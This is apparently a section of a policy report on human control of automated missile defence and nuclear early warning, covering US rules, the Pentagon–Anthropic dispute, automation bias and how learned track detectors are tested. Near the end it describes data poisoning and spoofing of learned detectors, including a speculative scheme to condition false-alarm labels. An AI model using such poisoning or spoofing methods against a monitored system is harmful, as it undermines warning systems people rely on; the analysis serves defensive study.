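His other premise, that the target is "something that's trying to get you", is also less certain in the boost phase. Kleppner and colleagues point out that the rocket might be on a peaceful space mission. After 45 or 65 seconds, the defence may know little more than that a large rocket is heading in a certain direction. Shooting it down by mistake could destroy another country's satellite or kill its astronauts.

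Even a correct shot can do harm on the ground. Breaking the rocket doesn't necessarily disable the warhead, which may carry on and land short of its target. A missile flying from North Korea to the United States would pass over China, Russia and Canada, among other places.

One possible compromise is to launch automatically and let a person call the interceptor off. Kleppner and colleagues assume that interceptors would receive nearly continuous updates on the target as they flew. A similar link could carry an order to miss. The person would then have part of the interceptor's flight, perhaps a minute or two, to look for signs of a mistake, and the defence would need no extra satellites. A cancelled shot would still use up an interceptor and leave a gap in coverage, and the unexplained launch might alarm other countries. An enemy who could forge the order could switch off the defence.

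### What American rules allow

The Pentagon's main policy is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last revised in January 2023. It requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before units receive them. It exempts operator-supervised systems, such as Phalanx, that provide local defence for a crewed base, ship or vehicle against very fast or very numerous attacks and that target objects, not people.

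The exemption removes only the extra review. According to the Department of Defense's summary, the directive still requires realistic testing, and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the Pentagon for keeping that phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. That is a reasonable answer for a Phalanx gun with five seconds to fire, but it also lets officials defend almost any arrangement as appropriate.

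In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the policy every year. The deadline passed in September at the latest, and by early October there was no clear public sign of a new text. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. That definition describes a human on the loop and doesn't require anyone to approve an action first.

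The Pentagon's doctrine for choosing targets suggests the same direction. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new text looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require complete autonomy. It covers targeting in general, including attack, not just missile defence. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

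Congress may put some of this into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would require autonomous weapons to let people supervise them, intervene and return them to manual control, and to record why they selected a target. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's independent testing office would check that the weapons work against adaptive enemies. That office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

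A stricter rule has existed for boost-phase defence since 1987, when Congress was funding the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. Section 224 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987) forbids federal agencies to plan, fund or support command systems that would let such a defence open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The rule also covers the short period after the boost phase, when the missile releases its warheads. A government compilation dated February 2025 still includes the section.

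The section's meaning depends mostly on three words. "Affirmative" seems to rule out a system that fires unless somebody objects, so the supervised mode of a Patriot battery would not be enough. "Permit" suggests that the rule applies to the capability itself, so a system with an automatic mode would arguably break it even if the operators never planned to use that mode. "Appropriate" leaves open who decides, so that person could be a junior officer at a console.

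The section is less clear about how much one decision can cover. A commander might switch the system on at the start of a crisis and call that an affirmative decision to fire at anything launched from a given area during the next day. If lawyers accepted this, the defence could fire without pausing and still comply. If they required a decision for each attack, the government would need thousands of extra satellites, roughly as in the right-hand column of the interceptor table. I think the second reading fits the section's purpose better, because the first would allow nearly everything that Congress seems to have wanted to prevent.

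Golden Dome's space-based interceptors don't fit the Pentagon's exemption, since defending a continent from uncrewed satellites isn't local defence of a crewed base or ship. Officials could still approve them through the full review. But a Pentagon directive can't override a statute, so section 224 would apply whatever the new version allows. American rules are strictest for the kind of interception that leaves the least time. Interceptors that strike during the coasting phase or re-entry fall outside section 224, so the Pentagon has more freedom to automate them.

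### Golden Dome and the dispute with Anthropic

Michael says the military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, and he puts missile defence at the low-risk end. He argues that a human operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" what they are shooting at. He is probably right, which is a good reason not to expect much from a visual check. But Agahi's point about context still holds, since an operator may know that relations are calm.

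He made these remarks while explaining a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic had refused to let the government use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In early December 2025, Michael asked Dario Amodei, its chief executive, whether the company would refuse to help because of its rule on autonomous weapons if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them.

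Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, gives two versions of Amodei's answer. People familiar with the administration said he replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every version of the contract language the company proposed would have allowed missile defence. Amodei told the Pentagon again in February 2026 that it could use Claude to automate missile defence.

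Nobody has published a recording or transcript that would settle what Amodei said in December, but Michael's later account largely agrees with Anthropic's on the more important point. He recalls that the company offered an exception when he raised the hypersonic missile, and another for drone swarms. He objected that a list of exceptions wouldn't work because he couldn't predict every use of AI for the next 20 years, and he wanted permission for all lawful uses. By the end, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should set the limits on uses other than missile defence.

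Anthropic's other objection was that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". This can be consistent with offering to automate missile defence if errors matter less there. A system that is too unreliable to choose people as targets might be acceptable for shooting at objects that are almost certainly missiles. Its use would be harder to justify in the boost phase, when the object might be a space launch vehicle.

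It is also unclear what Claude would do in an interception. Specialised software can calculate a rocket's path from infrared data without a chatbot. A general model could help to write that software, summarise reports for commanders or assign interceptors to targets, and a mistake would have very different consequences in each case. Anthropic's objection is much stronger for assigning interceptors than for the other two uses.

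The Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to accept its terms and, when talks failed, designated the company a supply chain risk, which cut off its defence work. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Michael said Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. A US appeals court has since upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline that ran beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

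The June memorandum extends the Pentagon's position to all suppliers. It requires national security agencies to make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on. It also gives defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until about October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing such systems.

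## The view that a person at the end of the chain is not enough

People who hold the third view of human control agree that a person should make the final decision, but they doubt that this prevents many mistakes if software has shaped most of what the person knows. They worry that a president could personally approve every nuclear launch and still have almost no chance of stopping one that rested on a false alarm. Isabelle Williams takes this position in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026). She considers human authority over nuclear decisions important but "not sufficient", because AI is entering the intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support that leaders use to understand a crisis.

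### How approval could become empty

Different authors stress different parts of the argument, which fit together roughly like this:

1. Software selects, combines and frames what the person sees.
2. The person has too little time to check it against anything else.
3. The person can't inspect the reasoning that produced it.
4. A person who can't check a machine's report will usually accept it.
5. Approval counts as control only if the person could have noticed a serious error and refused.
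6. So a government can keep its promise of human approval to the letter while the approval stops few errors or none.

The first four premises are empirical and could be true of one warning system and false of another. The fifth is a claim about what "control" should mean. A government could reject it and say that presidential approval exists to make an elected person responsible, whether or not that person can spot a faulty sensor. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, states generally agree that human control matters but have not agreed on how to define it. The older American practice is closer to the fifth premise. Klare and Liang explain in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) that having a human in the loop historically meant that people made launch decisions and also verified and analysed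 the warning data and dealt with technical problems.

Jon Wolfsthal gives an example of the first premise in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists. He imagines a screen showing either a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" or a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same satellite image, but the second adds a guess about what the other side intends.

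In the same report, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, defends the second premise. He thinks there would probably be too little time to verify an AI system's conclusions independently. His argument is more convincing for a submarine-launched missile than for an intercontinental attack on the United States, where radar can provide an independent check if the president waits for it.

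On the third premise, Messmer (*What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, 2025) contrasts systems that follow written rules, and so reach the same result each time, with neural networks, whose decisions are hard to explain. But lack of time may matter more than opacity. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) concedes that even people who fully understand a system's logic may fail to check its output because they have too little time or the data are too complex.

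Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who rejected the false alarm in 1983, didn't need to follow the computer's reasoning either. He doubted the United States would attack with only five missiles and knew the warning system was new, as Messmer recounts. In a 2024 article for War on the Rocks, Depp and Scharre add that the early warning radars hadn't detected any missiles. A person with time and independent evidence can therefore catch an error in a system that nobody can explain. But if software merged satellite and radar data into a single confidence score, an officer might never learn that the two disagreed. A better design would show both results next to the score.

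The fourth premise depends largely on experiments on automation bias, but operators' concern for their careers also matters. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) point out that an operator who wrongly overrides a system may be blamed personally, while one who wrongly accepts its advice can blame the machine. The pressure to accept the system's advice may be even stronger in missile warning, because Strategic Command's labels for the two errors already suggest that a miss is worse than a false alarm.

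Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest a method that could show how much human approval contributes. Engineers would draw an event tree, starting from a fault such as software inventing threat data, and multiply the chances that each safeguard fails to catch it. Each chance has to assume that the earlier safeguards have already failed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that software reports a false attack once in ten years, other systems miss the error one time in 1,000, and people then miss it one time in 100. The yearly chance of an accidental launch is:

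*0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million*

If people approve whatever reaches them, the last factor becomes 1 and the risk is a hundred times higher, even though the same people must still give the same approvals. Saltini and Pan give one in ten million a year as an example of an acceptable limit, and the risk is above it in both cases.

Messmer notes that Patriot batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were in the loop. But supporters of automated interception could accept this evidence and argue that if human approval catches few errors and uses up scarce seconds, it should be dropped and the software improved. That is a reasonable answer when the target is almost certainly a missile. For nuclear retaliation, the weakness of human approval is a reason to slow the process down or keep learned software out of it, since nobody can recall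 the missiles.

### Whether the shortage of time is anyone's choice

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time that is inherently scarce from time that people have made scarce. Their example of inherent scarcity is nuclear early warning, because a missile arrives in less than 30 minutes and no order can extend that time.

Their example of induced scarcity is Israel's reported use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza. They rely on investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call, which quoted unnamed Israeli sources. One source said output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, about 730 times as many. Another said he would spend about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The sources also said that superiors judged staff by the number of targets they produced. The system reportedly erred in about 10% of cases. Nobody has confirmed these accounts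 officially, and the case concerns neither missile warning nor interception. It does illustrate how a review can become very short even when no incoming missile limits the time available. The commanders could, in principle, have hired more reviewers or approved fewer targets.

The two kinds of scarcity need different remedies, but they are harder to separate in missile warning than the example suggests. The missile's flight time is fixed, but the need to decide before it lands comes partly from a policy of launching before the warheads arrive. Boost-phase interception is similar, since the burn time is fixed but a government can gain decision time by adding interceptors. Regional commanders also chose their "assured" warning policy.

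AI might not relieve the inherent shortage much either. Amoroso and colleagues argue that supporters of AI in early warning forget the time needed to check its output:

*time gained = time the software saves − extra time spent checking it*

If software shortened the crews' first assessment from three minutes to one, but they then needed two minutes to check the result, they would save no time. They would need to check even if the software had been highly accurate in tests, because test results show how often it errs, not whether a particular alarm is an error. The weakness in this argument is that crews already spend part of the three minutes checking. If the software did the rest of the work faster, they could check as carefully as before and still save time. Blair's timeline doesn't show how much of the three minutes goes to checking.

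The saved minutes would also come before the radars could detect anything, which would still be minute 10 at the earliest. If crews reported at minute 2 instead of minute 4, and every later step also happened two minutes earlier, the president could start deliberating at minute 8 instead of minute 10. The extra two minutes would help advisers join the call, but the president would have only satellite data during that time.

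Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop also raised the possibility that AI could shorten decision time by encouraging everyone to decide faster. AI would then be causing the shortage of time, and a promise of human approval wouldn't prevent that.

### Why an accurate warning may not be enough

A person can also approve a bad response to an accurate warning. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for the Singapore research school RSIS, separates warning (detecting that something unusual is happening) from interpretation (working out its purpose). When China held military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, Taiwan reported the ships and aircraft, but governments still couldn't tell whether China was sending a political signal, practising coercion or preparing for war.

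AI can greatly speed up detection. Phua doubts that it can do the same for interpretation, because leaders have to weigh competing explanations, consult allies and consider how their own actions will look. Similarly, SIPRI says that software is good at predicting a missile's point of impact, which follows from physics, but not an adversary's intentions.

The gap is dangerous because leaders usually need less confidence to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion. They may raise readiness or send more surveillance aircraft while they are still unsure, and the other side may take these steps for preparations to attack. Each government then reacts partly to what its own measures provoked. Phua proposes four questions to ask before acting on an AI-enabled warning:

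- Can others see the response?
- Can the government reverse it if the assessment changes?
- Does it create commitments that are hard to undo?
- Does it close off options before leaders understand what is happening?

These questions cover steps that a rule about the final decision leaves out. In the American system, officers in a threat assessment conference can order preparation of an airborne command post before anyone brings in the president. They can easily cancel the order, but an opponent who saw the aircraft take off might not know why it did.

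Phua's distinction matters most in the hours or days before a launch. Once a warning system reports missiles in flight, the most urgent question is whether they are real, which is mainly a matter of detection. Interpretation still matters then, because a single rocket could be an attack, a test or a satellite launch.

### Influence from outside the nuclear system

AI outside the nuclear chain could also affect a president's decision. SIPRI focuses on AI in conventional forces, which often share equipment with nuclear ones. Russia's Iskander launchers, for example, can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. Software that exaggerated a conventional threat could therefore lead officers to expect a nuclear one. SIPRI is concerned mainly that machines will undermine "the conditions needed to exercise human input" as information moves up the chain, and less that they will replace people.

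Shanahan adds that leaders may not know that AI has influenced what they read. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on an adversary's exercises, and a colleague might put the summary into a wider assessment without mentioning its origin. Nuclear planners could then rely on that assessment. The American promise to keep a human in the loop for all "critical" actions offers little help, because people may not have considered the summary a critical action, and a human did approve it.

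This version of the view is the broadest and has the least evidence. SIPRI and Shanahan argue mainly from how military systems are connected, and neither describes a case in which AI in conventional military systems led a government towards nuclear use. SIPRI calls the subject relatively underexplored.

### What the critics want

Few of these writers would ban AI from everything connected with nuclear weapons. Their proposals fall roughly into three groups: limits on AI in warning, more time for decisions, and review of the whole chain.

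Klare and Liang make the firmest proposal about warning. They think it is premature to rely on machine-learning software for pattern analysis in strategic early warning, since developers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks. They also want to separate warning systems from those that authorise the use of nuclear weapons, so that a person must carry information from one to the other. The Federation of American Scientists workshop took a milder view, counting early warning among the lower-stakes uses, at least for software that follows written rules. Messmer is more hopeful than either and thinks AI in early warning could reduce the risk of escalation if it gave leaders more time.

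The Federation asks governments to compare AI with changes in doctrine, organisation or simpler technology, which might gain as much time at less risk. Amoroso and colleagues want designers to slow the process at the points where people make the most serious judgements. This would be hard within a seven-minute deliberation unless governments also changed what must happen by the end of it.

Shanahan calls for studies that cover conventional sensors and intelligence systems as well as nuclear ones, and wants officials to disclose any generative AI used in an assessment that supports nuclear options. Williams proposes independent fail-safe reviews. Because AI changes so quickly, she doubts that engineers can test a system adequately once and then expect it to behave as designed.

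### The reply from the old system

The best reply to this view is that leaders have always depended on processed information they couldn't inspect. Presidents hear a summary of what crews conclude from a satellite's infrared data and don't examine the data themselves. If final approval is meaningless whenever the leader can't examine the reasoning, it was largely meaningless before anyone considered machine learning. The useful test would then be whether learned software is worse than what it replaces.

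Several critics accept part of this. SIPRI says that automation bias isn't new in military systems, RSIS describes AI as a new pressure on an old form of crisis instability, and Shanahan allows that some of AI's effects may not differ much from those of earlier technology. Saltini and Pan come closest to adopting the test, proposing that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use and holding states responsible for preventing accidents whether their systems run on "floppy disks or frontier AI".

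The old system also contains more AI than some descriptions imply. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States already uses rule-based AI to combine data for early warning. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any state intending to integrate AI directly into NC3, but he probably meant learned software. Replacing written rules with a learned detector would therefore be a smaller step than adding AI to a system that had none, though it could still be risky.

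Critics can reasonably reply that although a president couldn't check the old rules, an engineer could read them and trace an error to its cause. With a learned detector, perhaps nobody in the chain could do so fully. That loss matters even if the president is no less able to check the system than before.

Scharre would probably reject the comparison as too lenient. He told Breaking Defense (2025) that self-driving cars still make occasional fatal mistakes despite abundant real-world training data, which a system for detecting nuclear attacks would lack. In his view, nuclear command and control requires "zero tolerance for failures". The older warning system has never met that standard either. If even a very small chance of an accidental launch is unacceptable, his objection applies to any policy of launching on a warning, with or without AI.

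A fair comparison would also have to include the people who use the detector. Return to the event tree, and suppose learned software reports a false attack once in 100 years instead of once in ten. If people trust it so much that they now miss one error in five instead of one in 100, the yearly risk becomes:

*0.01 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.000002, or two in a million*

The detector is ten times better, yet the risk of an accidental launch has doubled. If trust in it had risen only slightly, the risk would have fallen. Testing the detector alone can't show whether the risk will rise or fall. Participants in the Federation's workshop knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command, or for comparing them with alternatives.

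## How learned detectors differ from fixed sensor logic

Critics of final approval worry more about learned detectors than about the fixed sensor logic that warning crews have used for decades. Engineers write the detection rules in fixed logic, such as a signal threshold and a test of the track's shape, whereas an algorithm fits a learned detector's decision rule to example data. Both kinds make mistakes, but they differ mainly in how much anyone can know beforehand about the mistakes that will reach the person in charge.

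Missile warning has mostly used fixed logic. Mishra and Reiner write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable.

### A fixed rule and its false alarm rate

A radar divides the sky into cells, each covering a small range of distances and directions, and measures the power that returns from each one. Even an empty cell returns some power, because of noise in the receiver and stray echoes. The noise varies with the weather and the direction, so a single threshold for the whole sky would work badly. Engineers often compare each cell with its neighbours instead:

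*raise an alarm if the power in the cell is more than α times the average power in N neighbouring cells*

Suppose the noise power in every cell follows an exponential distribution, a standard model for receiver noise, with the same average everywhere and no connection between cells. The chance that an empty cell raises an alarm is then:

*P = (1 + α/N)^(−N)*

If the average noise were known exactly, a threshold set at α times that average would give a false alarm probability of e^(−α). In practice, the radar estimates the average from N neighbouring cells, and the estimate is sometimes too low. Averaging over the possible noise values in those cells changes the probability to (1 + α/N)^(−N). The actual noise level cancels out, so the false alarm rate is the same in strong and weak noise.

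With 16 neighbours and a target of one false alarm in a million, the multiplier is:

*α = 16 × (1,000,000^(1/16) − 1) = 16 × 1.371 ≈ 21.9*

A cell therefore has to be about 22 times as strong as the average of its neighbours. If the noise level were known exactly, 13.8 times would be enough. Having to estimate the noise raises the threshold, and some weak targets will fall below it.

Even if noise crosses the threshold in only one in a million cells, a radar with a million cells that scans the sky every ten seconds would produce about one false detection per scan, or 8,640 a day, which is far too many. Designers reduce the number by requiring several detections that could belong to one moving object. If a missile could move into any of 100 cells between scans, the chance that noise crosses the threshold in one of those cells on the scan after a false detection is about one in 10,000. The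 chance of that happening on two scans in a row is about one in 100 million. Requiring the third detection to fall in one of the five cells closest to the path suggested by the first two reduces the chance by another factor of 20.

| What the radar requires before reporting a track | False reports from noise alone |
|---|---|
| One detection | 8,640 a day |
| Three detections in a row that one object could have caused | One in about 32 years |
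| The same, with the third close to the predicted path | One in about 630 years |

The numbers are illustrative, but radar designers normally use this method to estimate, before a radar is built, how often noise will cause a false track.

The guarantee holds only while the noise matches the assumption. If the noise in one cell is three times as strong as in its neighbours, perhaps at the edge of a storm, the chance of a false alarm in that cell rises from one in a million to about one in 400. If it is ten times as strong, the chance is about one in eight. The table's figures apply only if each scan's errors are independent, so repeated detections don't help much when the cause persists from scan to scan. The false alarms of 1960, when a radar picked up echoes from the Moon, and of 1983, when sunlight on clouds misled Soviet satellites, both came from conditions the designers had not accounted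 for.

The same rule can hide real missiles. If two equally strong echoes are close enough to count as each other's neighbours, each raises the other's threshold to at least 21.9/16 (about 1.4) times its own strength, so neither can trigger an alarm, however strong they are. Designers know about this problem and can reduce it, for example by comparing the cell with a middle-ranking neighbour instead of the average. They can find the flaw from the formula before the radar misses a missile.

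### How an algorithm fits a detector to examples

For a detector that separates missile tracks from false ones, the process goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers collect recorded tracks and label each one real or false, according to what analysts later established.
2. They describe every track by a set of numbers, such as its speed and altitude. Large neural networks can work from the images themselves.
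3. An algorithm fits a score between 0 and 1. In a simple version it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get a total *z*, and converts that into a score *s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). It then adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, which is −ln(*s*) for a real missile and −ln(1 − *s*) for a false track. A real missile that scores 0.5 costs 0.7, while one that scores 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes count for much more than hesitant ones.
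4. Engineers choose the threshold on held-out data, meaning examples that the algorithm didn't use for fitting. On the fitted examples the detector would look better than it is.
5. They measure the errors on a further set of examples, fix the weights and put the detector into service.

The best-documented American example is False Track Reduction using Machine Learning, software that Northrop Grumman developed for the Space Force's infrared satellites. Crews want it because they track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an official Space Force article. These false alarms are tracks that a crew reviews and dismisses, not reports of an attack on the United States. The algorithms assess dozens of features of each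 track, including motion, speed and altitude. In a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, they could have removed 80% of the false ones without discarding any real events.

That would cut the crews' load to about 1,300 tracks a month and 240 false alarms per real event. Writing rules by hand for dozens of features at once would be hard. Hruby and Miller point out that with enough training data, machine learning usually covers many more conditions than written rules do. Written rules are brittle too, and fail when something happens that nobody wrote a rule for.

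The study supports the claim about false tracks much better than the claim that no missile will be lost. The Space Force's figures imply only five or so real events a month. If the study had the same mix of tracks as the crews' daily work, about 83 of the 100,000 were real. Losing none of 83 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true loss rate of up to 3.5%. If the team had added recordings of 10,000 real events, losing none would put the limit at 0.03%. Sodders doesn't give the split between real and false tracks, or say whether the study tested the software on missile types missing from its training data.

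### Why the errors are harder to predict

No formula gives a learned detector's false alarm rate, so engineers have to measure it. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they need about three million independent examples of false tracks or empty scenes with no alarms. Researchers often count infrared detectors' false alarms per pixel, so a low rate can still mean many false detections. At one in a million, a sensor with a million pixels that takes one image a second would produce 86,400 a day. A learned detector therefore needs track tests after it, just as the radar rule does.

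A detector's performance on held-out data predicts its future performance only if future data resemble the held-out data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it receives in use, and missile warning has several sources of it. John Stengel, who directs the relevant work at Northrop, told C4ISRNET that sensors produce more false tracks as they become more sensitive. He also said that when a country introduces a new weapon, engineers have to add it to the training scenarios. The detector is therefore least prepared for the first launches of a new missile, which analysts also know least about.

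Fixed logic also performs worse when conditions change, as the radar example showed. But the radar rule rests on a few assumptions, and an engineer can monitor each one, for instance by checking whether the noise is even across neighbouring cells. A learned detector's assumptions are implicit in its training examples, so people may not discover that it relied on, say, the typical angle of the sun over a test range until launches come from somewhere else.

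A learned detector can also misclassify unfamiliar objects with high confidence. For example, a detector that uses speed alone might be fitted to false tracks at around 1 km per second and missiles at around 5. Its score might be 0.5 at 3 km per second and 0.95 at 5. The same formula would give a meteor at 20 km per second a score of more than 0.9999999999, although no missile flies that fast. The score reflects how far the object lies beyond the fitted boundary, and nothing in the training data required it to fall again at higher speeds.

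A speed limit would easily prevent this mistake, but engineers can't inspect every odd combination of dozens of features. They can check whether tracks that score 0.95 turn out to be missiles 95% of the time, but only for the kinds of objects in the held-out data. Software can partly address this by separately measuring how unfamiliar a track is and sending strange cases to a person whatever their score.

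Stengel told C4ISRNET that the software would do something like this, showing an operator tracks that don't look like real missiles so that a person could make the decision. It is unclear how this fits with the Space Force's 80%, since the software would save operators little work if they still had to look at every rejected track. Perhaps it removes the tracks with the lowest scores and passes on the doubtful ones. Operators would then catch errors the software made with low confidence but not those it made with high confidence, and a new missile with a strange flight path might cause either kind.

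Deception makes this worse because an opponent can look for the unfamiliar cases. Hruby and Miller describe two methods, data poisoning and spoofing. In data poisoning, someone inserts training examples that teach the system to make mistakes, and the damage may stay hidden until a mistake occurs. In spoofing, someone designs an input to cause a wrong answer, often by changing an image too slightly for people to notice.

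Both attacks are harder to carry out against a warning satellite than against a photo on a computer. An attacker who hasn't broken into the network would have to create the false pattern with real heat sources, seen from orbit through the atmosphere. But opponents supply much of the training data, which consists largely of their own launches, fires and tests. A country could conceivably light fires with a certain pattern for years, let American analysts label them false alarms, and later make a launch look similar, though this is speculative. Fixed rules can be exploited too, and an opponent who knew the radar rule above could fly missiles side by side to hide them.

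The shortage of real attacks to train on, which Scharre and other critics stress, limits some tasks much more than others. Hruby and Miller note that data exist on the signatures of ballistic missile launches, and that engineers could add simulated signatures for newer or less tested missiles by modelling how their rockets burn. There is very little data on failures of early-warning systems and none on a mass nuclear attack. Learned software therefore has a much better basis for judging whether a bright spot is a rocket than for judging whether several rockets are an attack.

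As long as its weights stay the same, a learned detector is as repeatable as a written rule and always gives the same score for the same input. But when engineers retrain it to recognise a new missile, the algorithm may adjust every weight, which can change the scores of unrelated tracks. Engineers can usually work out which cases a change to one written rule will affect, but after retraining a detector they have to test it again to find out which scores have changed.

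In interception, Lockheed Martin already analyses mission data from Aegis warships and uses it to update the weights in its software, according to its page *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More*. The company claims that the system continually gets better at detecting threats. Its *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) says that the Next Generation Interceptor, a planned defence against intercontinental missiles, is meant to learn continuously from flight and sensor data. Neither page gives error rates before and after an update.

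### How long a test would have to run

Suppose a government wants to show that a warning system sends out a false report of an attack less than once in ten years. If false reports occur independently at a steady rate *r* per year, the chance of getting none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). To rule out a rate of one in ten years with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when *r* is 0.1:

*e^(−0.1T) = 0.05, so T = 3.0/0.1 ≈ 30 years*

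A single false report during the test would lengthen it considerably.

| Claim | Years of testing with no false report | Years if there is one false report |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one in 10 years | 30 | 47 |
| Less than one in 100 years | 300 | 474 |
| Less than one in 1,000 years | 3,000 | 4,744 |

A shorter test without a false report does little to help a buyer tell a good detector from a worse one. The event tree for accidental launch compared a detector that reports a false attack once in ten years with one that does so once in 100. The better detector would have a 95% chance of getting through a five-year trial without a false report, and the worse one would have a 61% chance.

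Missed detections are easier to test, at least for single launches. About 300 real launches without a miss would show that the miss rate is below 1%. The Space Force's figures imply about five real events a month, so this would take between four and five years. Nobody can collect examples of a mass attack in the same way.

The arithmetic also applies to fixed logic, and no government waited 30 years before relying on its first warning radars, but those systems have since built up decades of service. Each time a learned detector is retrained, its past performance becomes weaker evidence about the version now in use. With monthly updates, 30 years of service would be the record of 360 different detectors. Because they would have a lot in common, the earlier record would provide some evidence about the latest version, but not enough to meet the 95% standard.

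Running several sensors at once can shorten the wait for evidence if they fail independently. Six satellites over five years provide 30 satellite-years, which is useful evidence about faults that affect one satellite at a time but much weaker evidence about a cause that affects all six. Engineers can replay old recordings quickly, but replaying ten years of recordings repeatedly adds no weather, launches or accidents from outside those ten years.

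Another option is to run the new detector beside the old one without letting the new one send reports. With 6,500 tracks a month, the two would soon disagree often enough for analysts to learn a lot about common errors, but a mistake that happens once in ten years would probably not show up.

Simulation looks like a way around the problem, because a computer can run through a million years of sensor data. But the false alarm rate has two parts:

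*total rate = rate from causes in the simulation + rate from causes nobody thought to include*

Running more simulated years gives a more certain estimate of how a detector performs under the simulated conditions, but it doesn't reduce uncertainty about conditions the simulation leaves out. Simulation can replace much of the testing where engineers understand the physics, such as sensor noise, the angle of the sun or the brightness of a known rocket motor. It can also expose software faults by testing how the system handles missing or garbled data. It is much less useful for finding surprises, because designers can only simulate conditions they have thought of. Designers who had thought to simulate false alarms from the rising Moon would also have thought to write a rule to reject them.

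Engineers run another risk when they both train and test a detector on simulated attacks. Simulated plumes may be slightly too smooth or fade too regularly, and the detector may learn that quirk. Testing it on more data from the same simulator would give excellent results and miss the problem. Testing on real recordings avoids this for launches, but no recordings of a mass attack exist.

Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that methods for testing and validating AI were at a very early stage and had to improve before military use would be safe. Better methods could find many more ordinary errors, but they can't replace years of experience. A claim that false attack reports are extremely rare therefore has to depend on other parts of the system, such as a second sensor whose errors are independent of the first sensor's.

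### What American missile warning uses and wants

Hruby and Miller cite Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, who expected AI in nuclear systems to be rule-based because the consequences of failure would be so severe. The American warning system probably already uses machine learning more than they expected, though much of the evidence comes from companies selling the technology.

NORAD uses a tool called Pathfinder to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Before Pathfinder, the data stayed in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner list the tool as an example of machine learning and say it has helped operators assess threats faster. Combining the data helps crews see what the sensors have picked up, but deciding whether a missile is on its way is a different job.

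The status of the false-track software is less clear. The Space Force planned to accept it for operations by the second quarter of fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2025. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also reported that it would enter the satellites' ground stations in 2025. But in November 2026, Agahi was still writing about what it could do "if successful". Similar software may be in use. According to Edwards (2026), in *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making*, the framework's examples of specialised AI include "systems that help missile warning operators identify tracked threats". That description would fit the Northrop software but doesn't name it.

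The software's place in the processing chain limits the harm it can do. Sodders says it would go into the existing system without disrupting the algorithms already there. The older processing would presumably still find the tracks, and the learned software would remove some of them. A filter like that can remove a real missile's track but can't create a false one. When the decision is whether to retaliate, missing a missile is the safer error, although crews might become more willing to believe the tracks that remain. Troops targeted by a regional missile, however, could get no warning if its track were removed.

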